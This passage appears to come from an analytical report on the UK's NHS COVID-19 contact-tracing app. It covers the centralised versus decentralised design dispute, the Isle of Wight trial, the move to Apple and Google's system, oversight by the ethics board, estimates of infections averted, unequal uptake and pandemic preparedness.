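The most public dispute was over where the app should match infected people with their contacts. Suppose Amira and Ben, who both use the app, sit next to each other on a train. Their phones exchange anonymous codes over Bluetooth and store them. Two days later Amira develops a fever and reports it.

In the centralised design, which NHSX chose, Amira's phone sends a server its record of proximity events, including the one with Ben. The server then holds a record that the two phones were near each other. According to Hinch and colleagues, it scores each event by signal strength (a rough guide to distance), duration and how infectious Amira probably was at the time. If Ben's total is high enough, the server alerts him.

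In a decentralised design, Amira's phone uploads only the codes it has sent out. Ben's phone downloads the codes of infected users, finds one that it has received and calculates the risk. He still gets an alert, but the server has no record that his phone was near Amira's.

Fraser said his team had no part in choosing the design. NHSX asked what epidemiologists could do with the central data, and they answered that it could help them understand and respond to superspreading, in which one person infects many others. But they thought public trust and uptake mattered more. The EAB heard that the central data might also let officials spot attempts to manipulate the system, give contacts more precise advice, withdraw mistaken alerts and trace the contacts of contacts.

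Some of these benefits mattered mainly because the app relied on reported symptoms. Anyone could send a hoax alert by claiming to have a fever, and alerts sent in good faith would often be mistaken if most fevers had other causes. By 4 June NHSX was planning a second version that would send alerts only after a positive test. This change weakened the case for central data, although such data could still help researchers study superspreading and learn which contacts were most dangerous.

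Critics objected to central data because it would show who had met whom. Fraser recalled that privacy campaigners and scholars considered this more sensitive than information people volunteer about themselves. Their concern is illustrated by the NHSX app's design, which changed a phone's code once a day, whereas Apple and Google's system changed it every 15 minutes. The Ethics Advisory Board noted that a longer-lasting code could reveal whether someone who was supposed to be isolating was still meeting people, and might help to enforce quarantine. NHSX mentioned this use in briefings, but the board never found out whether it was the reason for the daily code.

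On 18 May Montgomery emailed Gould about the choice between a centralised and a decentralised app. The board thought that NHSX's safeguards reduced the privacy advantage of a decentralised app but did not remove it. It recommended neither design because it thought ministers should decide. If they chose to hold data centrally, the board wanted them to explain publicly why the benefits outweighed the loss of privacy. It believed nobody had yet done this clearly.

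A second email, on 11 June, dealt with how long to keep data. The board distinguished three purposes:

- Phones should keep their records of contacts only for as long as infection was possible.
- The NHS could keep data that users had submitted while it was needed to detect false alerts and improve the app, and should then delete it.
- There might be compelling reasons to keep some data for research on future pandemics, but its value was uncertain, and the board wanted to know whether it could be fully anonymised and who would control access.

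The third point partly supports Parker and colleagues' case against automatic deletion. The board added that an independent body should act as gatekeeper, a job it did not consider suitable for an ethics advisory board.

### The Isle of Wight trial

The NHSX app went on trial on the Isle of Wight on 5 May, and the public could download it from 7 May. More than 54,000 people did so, or 38% of the island's population, well below the 56% in the simulations. Between 6 and 28 May, 1,524 people reported symptoms in the app, which led to alerts for 1,188 people. Conventional tracers received 160 cases in the same period and notified 163 contacts.

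The app therefore reached about seven times as many people as the tracers did, but these figures do not show how many of them had met someone with COVID-19. Users reported symptoms more than nine times as often as tracers received a case, even though most islanders did not have the app. Some of those users may have had COVID-19 without being tested, but the gap suggests that the board was right to worry about false alarms. Fraser later concluded that a national app should rely on test results rather than reported symptoms.

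Fraser was more positive about the trial's effect on the epidemic. Just before it began, the island had one of the fastest-growing epidemics in England, and soon afterwards one of the lowest values of R. He said that this was consistent with a large benefit but hard to prove in one place. The app was also only part of the trial, since a new testing and tracing programme began on the island the same day. An area with unusually fast growth is likely to move closer to the average even without any intervention. To his knowledge, no one on the app team had access to the app's data, so his group had to infer its effect from public health figures.

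NHSX also commissioned a survey of the island's residents, which received 18,000 responses and found that older people were less likely to use the app. The government reported that, in the trial, people were more likely to isolate when a person asked them to than when an app did. That is a problem for the Oxford model, because an instant alert is useful only if people act on it.

### Why NHSX abandoned the app

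The pilot app had a technical fault that better communication could not fix. Apple restricted apps' use of Bluetooth when they were not open on the screen, so two iPhones in people's pockets might not detect each other. NHSX asked Fraser to model an app in which iPhones could not detect each other. About half of the country's smartphones were iPhones, so roughly a quarter of encounters between users would be between two iPhones. Missing all of these would reduce tracing as much as a fall in uptake from 56% to about 48% would. Fraser replied that if this was the problem, NHSX should switch to Apple and Google's system.

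The two companies had announced that system on 10 April. It worked on both kinds of phone but only with a decentralised design. According to a timeline by the research centre PETRAS (2020), a data rights academic emailed NHSX and other public bodies the next day to say that the system appeared to break the British plan and would presumably require a rewrite of the app. Some members of the EAB doubted that Apple and Google would make an exception for Britain. NHSX explored the possibility for some time, but the companies made clear that they would not support a centralised app.

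On 18 June the government abandoned the NHSX pilot app in favour of one built on Apple and Google's system. It officially attributed the change to the original app's unreliability in tests. Fraser, who was not involved in the decision, understood that it rested on at least five considerations: privacy, the advantages of working with Apple and Google, problems in measuring distance, the iPhone fault and the two apps' different commercial suppliers. He also believed that the first app had caused little delay, because developers could not start on the replacement until the companies released their system in May.

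The board had said that ministers should weigh privacy against the benefits of centrally held data. In practice, Apple and Google largely decided the matter, because their operating systems ran more than 99% of British smartphones. Their design protected privacy better, but the board noted that it also made it harder to check how many alerts were false.

### How much oversight did the app have?

The first Oxford requirement was an inclusive and transparent board to oversee the app. The EAB, whose advice NHSX could ignore, met this requirement only in part. In April, Montgomery described the board as having "an essential oversight role on behalf of the public", but its final report stated that its job was to advise on the app and "not to oversee it".

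The board was also set up to advise on how to build the app, not whether to build one. Some people could reasonably conclude that unequal access to smartphones made any app unacceptable, but the board recognised that nobody with this view could do its job. It considered the arrangement acceptable as long as people could debate elsewhere whether to build an app, and believed they had done so in Britain. The board did not have time to hold a full public consultation, so it drew on focus groups and expert round tables.

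Transparency was poor too. The public did not learn that the board existed until 24 April, three weeks after its first meeting, and its letter came out after a further delay. The board asked for detailed results from tests at an air force base and on the Isle of Wight but did not receive them. NHSX told the board that the team thought it had solved the iPhone problem but did not explain how, and the board later concluded that the problem had remained. The board could hardly apply its principle of impact without knowing whether the app could detect other phones.

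Samuel and Lucivero (2021), in *Bringing ethics into governance*, interviewed eight people who had advised on the app, helped develop or govern it, or sat on the board. One said the developers had not seen reported symptoms as a problem until the board raised it. Another said the board had helped them resist pressure to collect location, age, ethnicity and other data. Montgomery could also raise concerns early because he attended meetings of the app's main oversight board as an observer.

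Other interviewees thought the board too weak. One said its members' only real power was to resign, and Samuel and Lucivero reported that some had threatened to do so. Two criticised how the government switched to Apple and Google's system. One of them called the process "murky" and said officials had not prepared the usual written assessment of the arguments, costs and risks.

These accounts call for some caution. Samuel and Lucivero approached 26 people, and the eight who agreed may have had stronger views than the rest. The researchers did not disclose the interviewees' roles, in order to protect them, so readers cannot tell what each was in a position to know. Lucivero also worked at Parker's centre, Ethox, though the study is still critical of how the project was run. One interviewee complained of misleading information about the phone problem, which agrees with the board's report, but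 the two accounts may not be independent because the interviewee could have been a member of the board.

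## Did the national app bear out the Oxford case?

The app released in England and Wales on 24 September 2020 was new, not a repaired version of the NHSX pilot app. It ran on Apple and Google's decentralised system and sent alerts only after a user had tested positive. Scotland and Northern Ireland released separate apps. Fraser's team stayed on as the national app's epidemiologists, under a subcontract from the Turing Institute. Mark Briers of the Turing Institute was the app's chief scientist.

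Fraser considers the final design closest to the simulated policy in which the app alerts direct contacts but not their households. That policy controlled the simulated epidemic only when the epidemic grew relatively slowly. The national app was slower than the simulated policy because it had to wait for a test result before alerting contacts.

The app also measured risk more crudely than the Oxford group had wanted. The group had proposed a score that accounted for whether people met indoors and whether they lived or worked together, and that officials would correct as data came in. After consulting Public Health England and others, officials instead matched the app to the human tracers' rule, which counted a contact as risky if it was within two metres and lasted at least 15 minutes. The app did not record whether people were indoors, for privacy reasons, although Briers's team had shown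 that phones could detect this.

The national app did more than trace contacts. Thompson (2025), in *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson*, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that mass adoption required features people would find useful in themselves. Thompson, a former executive at the online grocery company Ocado, ran the app from June to October 2020. Users could see the level of risk in their postcode district, check symptoms, order a test, count down their days of isolation and scan a QR code on entering a venue. Pubs and restaurants had been asking customers to check in since the summer, according to *The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app*. Fraser thinks the QR code attracted users because it was easier than writing their details in a book. This was a much milder incentive than the entry rules Parker and colleagues had contemplated, since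 people who did not want the app could still use the book.

### How many people used it

Thompson's team found that adoption of contact-tracing apps abroad ranged from 3% in Italy to 24% in Australia, and set a target of 40% of smartphone users. The app passed that target within three weeks. By 13 October, 17.5 million people had downloaded it, or 36% of adults and 46% of adults with a suitable phone. Uptake was a success by international standards, but fell far short of the 80% of smartphone users in Hinch and colleagues' simulations.

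Download figures also overstate use. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, counted about 16.5 million regular users between the launch and the end of December, or 28% of the whole population. The average over the first year was 25.3%.

Before any app existed, 74% of people surveyed by the Oxford group's collaborators said they would definitely or probably install one. The survey proved a poor guide to uptake, though it was never a forecast. A trial in the London borough of Newham, where seven in ten residents belong to ethnic minorities, gave some idea of what held people back. Thompson names three barriers: some residents had not heard of the app, some did not know about its privacy protections or did not believe in them, and some did not trust the government. Better publicity could deal with the first. Distrust is harder to address,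 because a decentralised design limits what a government can learn from an app but gives people no other reason to trust the government.

With 28% of the population using the app, the Oxford group's uptake-squared rule implies that only about 8% of random pairs of people would both have had it. On the earlier illustrative figures for detection and quarantine, the app would have prevented less than 5% of the transmission that tracing could in principle reach.

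The true figure was probably higher, because people do not meet at random. Suppose half the population lives in areas where 40% of people use the app, the other half lives where 16% do, and everyone meets only people from their own kind of area. Average uptake is still 28%, but both people have the app in about 9.3% of encounters instead of 7.8%. Actual uptake varied almost as widely, from an average of 15.8% in the tenth of local authority areas with the lowest uptake to 35.3% in the tenth with the highest. If app users also clustered within families, workplaces and groups of friends, the figure would be higher still.

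Users also reported more than their share of known infections. Fraser told the Inquiry that users usually entered over a third of the country's positive test results into the app, and over half for a long period. If half of known cases were users, and 28% of the people those cases met were too, the app could have recorded 14% of encounters between them. Entering a result did not alert anyone unless the user separately agreed to it.

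### How many infections it prevented

Wymant and colleagues estimated the app's effect up to the end of 2020 in two ways. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, later covered the whole first year. Fraser's statement to the Inquiry gives the main results:

| Period | Method | Cases averted (range) | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
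| September–December 2020 | Model based on alerts | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 4,200 |
| September–December 2020 | Comparison of neighbouring areas | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) | 8,700 |
| September 2020–September 2021 | Model based on alerts | About 1 million | About 9,600 |

The model starts from the alerts the app sent, about 1.7 million by the end of 2020. About 6% of the people who received one later tested positive. Sun, Shaw and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of model for Canada's app in *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*. Its inputs are the number of alerts, the share of recipients who were infected, the share of their onward infections that an alert could still prevent, how well recipients quarantined, and the size of the chain of infections that each would otherwise have started.

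On the British figures, about 102,000 of the 1.7 million alerts (6%) reached infected people. To avert 284,000 cases, each of those alerts must have prevented nearly three later infections on average. Some would have been among people the contact met directly, but many must have been further down the chain of transmission. The estimate therefore depends on two things the app could not observe: how much people reduced their contacts after an alert, and how many infections would have followed if they had not. The range around the first-year estimate comes from varying the assumed reduction in contacts.

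The second method compares neighbouring areas that had similar numbers of cases before the launch, to see whether those with more users afterwards had fewer cases. It needs neither assumption, but it is vulnerable to confounding. People who install an app may also be more likely to keep their distance, wear masks or work from home, and any of these would reduce cases. Matching the areas makes them more alike, but app use may still not be the only relevant difference between them.

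The model's estimate of 284,000 counts only infections prevented by alerts. The comparison's estimate of 594,000 also includes any benefit from the app's other features and any effect of cautious behaviour that happened to go with having it, which probably explains much of the gap. The two ranges overlap between 317,000 and 450,000, and Fraser regards the methods as broadly in agreement. The lower estimate is safer to use for the effect of contact tracing alone, though it too would be an overestimate if people ignored their alerts.

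Fraser offers further evidence that the app itself caused the reduction. During the first month, the team set the threshold for an alert very high as a precaution, and the app had much less effect. In the comparison of areas, each extra percentage point of the population using the app was associated with about 1.1% fewer cases in that first phase, but more than 2.5% fewer in the second. Good habits that accompanied app use should have helped in both phases. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because England went back into lockdown in November and some areas could follow the rules more easily than others.

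### Fewer cases, but no end to lockdown

An app that reaches so few encounters can still prevent many infections, because a small reduction in R compounds. If the app lowered R by 2%, then after 19 generations of five days each, roughly the time from the launch to the end of December, there would be about a third fewer new infections than without it. But an R of 1.2 would fall only to about 1.18, so the epidemic would still be growing.

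The national app therefore bore out one of the Oxford group's claims and left the more ambitious one unproven. Hinch and colleagues had predicted that an app would save lives even at low uptake, and the evaluations support this. Fraser attributes this to a small but steady reduction in transmission, which delayed infections until more people had been vaccinated. But the app did not make lockdown unnecessary. Uptake in England and Wales was half what the simulations required, and in January 2021 the country was in lockdown again with its schools closed. Parker and colleagues' argument from lockdown therefore did not apply to the app as people used it, and the app has to be justified by the infections it prevented alongside other measures.

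### Who did the evaluating

Almost all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the app. Fraser proposed it, advised on its design and then helped to evaluate it. Wymant, Ferretti, Bonsall and Lucie Abeler-Dörner, who worked on the first evaluation, had co-written the original *Science* article. So had Michelle Kendall, who led the second evaluation and had by then moved to the University of Warwick. Her co-authors' institutions included Zühlke, which developed the app, and the UK Health Security Agency, the government body that had taken over test and trace.

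Fraser counters that only a team working closely with the app's data system could have done the job rigorously, and that peer review in leading journals provided the independent scrutiny. The first point is plausible, since engineers were still building that system while the app was running, and temporary faults sometimes caused users to be counted twice. Peer reviewers can check whether a method is sound, but they cannot rerun the analysis with different assumptions about how people behaved. To its credit, the team published a wide range of estimates and used a second method that could have contradicted the first.

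Few other countries have results to compare with these. More than 80 countries developed contact-tracing apps, but Fraser believes that most were never evaluated in enough detail to show whether they were useful. He thinks this is partly because designers gave priority to privacy.

### What the app learned about risk

The national app collected some data centrally, but none of it showed who had met whom. Phones sent anonymous reports on how the app was working and, from April 2021, full details of each exposure to a confirmed case. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, supervised the collection, and an independent ethics group reviewed it.

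These records allowed Fraser's team to test whether Bluetooth signals can indicate who is likely to catch the virus, an assumption on which digital contact tracing depended. In an analysis published in 2024, the team examined 7 million contacts and found that the probability of a reported infection rose almost in proportion to the app's risk score. The signals were imperfect, but on average they distinguished dangerous contacts from safer ones.

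The same analysis found that the length of an encounter mattered more than the distance. An hour's exposure carried only a 1–2% risk in 2021–22, while exposure over several days, as in a household, carried a very high risk. Household contacts and people users met on several days, such as colleagues, made up less than a quarter of recorded contacts but about two-thirds of detected infections. Fraser estimates that rules based more on duration could have made tracing about 40% more effective, or cut the days spent in quarantine by a similar amount. The app already measured duration, so this change would not have required more intrusive data.

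These figures give some support to DELVE's decision to count household contacts separately. An app differs most from manual tracing when it alerts strangers, such as passengers on a train, but brief encounters with strangers accounted for only a small part of transmission. The app could still reach colleagues and friends faster than a human tracer, and it kept working when cases surged. Manual tracers notified the most contacts per case in May 2021, when there were few cases to trace.

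The analysis is also relevant to the dispute over deleting data. Parker and colleagues were right that such records would be valuable for research, but researchers got that value from anonymous records, without a central map of people's contacts. This weakens the case for the centralised design more than the case for research.

### Isolation and unequal use

If about 6% of those alerted later tested positive, about 1.6 million of the alerts sent by the end of 2020 went to people who did not. Some of these people may have been infected without taking a test, but for most of them, any time spent isolating was probably unnecessary. The alerts were far more selective than a lockdown but still imposed a heavy burden. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*, a study of discussion on Twitter, describes users' complaints about incorrect alerts and the effect of ten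 days' isolation on their income and well-being.

Resentment peaked in the summer of 2021, when the press called the flood of alerts a "pingdemic". If everyone had had the app, each case would have generated about 30 alerts by 1 June, up from about 10 during lockdown and roughly what the team expected without restrictions. Fraser maintains that the app was working as designed, and that infections soon fell partly because so many people were in quarantine. His own data suggest that the end of the European football championship also contributed, since contacts had surged during the tournament and infections reached their highest recorded level on the day of the final.

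He thinks quarantine for contacts stopped being proportionate in the spring of 2021, as vaccination spread, and that the government should have offered them regular rapid tests instead. The government kept the quarantine rule until 18 August. Whether an app is ethical can therefore change without any change to its code, because the burden on users depends on what the government asks them to do after an alert.

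The app's benefits were also uneven. Thompson's team released it in a dozen or more languages, wrote it for a reading age of eight or nine, and gave an internal group responsible for ethics, equality and accessibility the final say over every feature. Even so, uptake in the highest tenth of areas was more than twice that in the lowest. The equivalent gap for two doses of vaccine was much smaller, 75.4% against 56%. Fraser also states that uptake in the most deprived areas was less than a third of that in more affluent ones, which is hard to reconcile with his figures for the highest and lowest tenths unless he means a few extreme cases. Poorer areas therefore got less protection from the app, and the gap in protection was wider than the gap in uptake because both people in an encounter needed to have it. Based on the area averages, both would have had the app in about 12% of encounters in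 the highest tenth and 2.5% in the lowest.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) published its report on testing, tracing and isolation on 19 November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, it found that the apps had accessibility problems, particularly for digitally excluded groups, and that a lack of financial and practical support made it harder for people to isolate. Parker and colleagues had named that support as a condition in May 2020. The lack of it also affects the estimates of cases averted, since an alert doesn't prevent infections if the recipient cannot afford to stay at home.

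### Keeping an app ready

The government closed the national app on 27 April 2023, and Apple and Google withdrew the underlying system that September, as they had promised from the outset. Fraser told the Inquiry that Britain now has no standing capacity for digital contact tracing, and that the UK Health Security Agency would need about three months to deploy a new app. He wants that cut to three or four weeks. He called the national app's cost very low compared with other measures but gave no figure. The budget for an app would also leave out what isolation costs the people who receive its alerts.

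Fraser thinks an app deployed before the end of January 2020 might plausibly have averted the first lockdown in the form it took. This is much more speculative than his estimates for the national app. Britain had a reliable test that January but lacked the laboratory capacity to use it widely, and it stopped most community testing in March, so an app that relied on positive results would have had few to act on. It is also unclear how many people would have installed one before they felt threatened. Fraser directs a research programme on digital preparedness for pandemics, so he has a professional interest in the answer. However, he recommends combining an app with permanent capacity for testing and manual tracing, financial support for people in quarantine, and regular tests in place of quarantine where possible.

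The Inquiry's report recommends a single system for testing, tracing and isolation across the UK. In *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*, De Souza (2026) reported that the Association of Directors of Public Health welcomed the plan but wanted local teams to receive detailed data routinely, down to postcode level. The national app recorded only the wider postcode district, and even then many people doubted its privacy protections. A future app could supply more local detail only if its users accepted more intrusion.

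Any successor would also need the agreement of Apple and Google. Fraser wants the companies, health services and epidemiologists to settle the design before the next outbreak, while there is time to negotiate.
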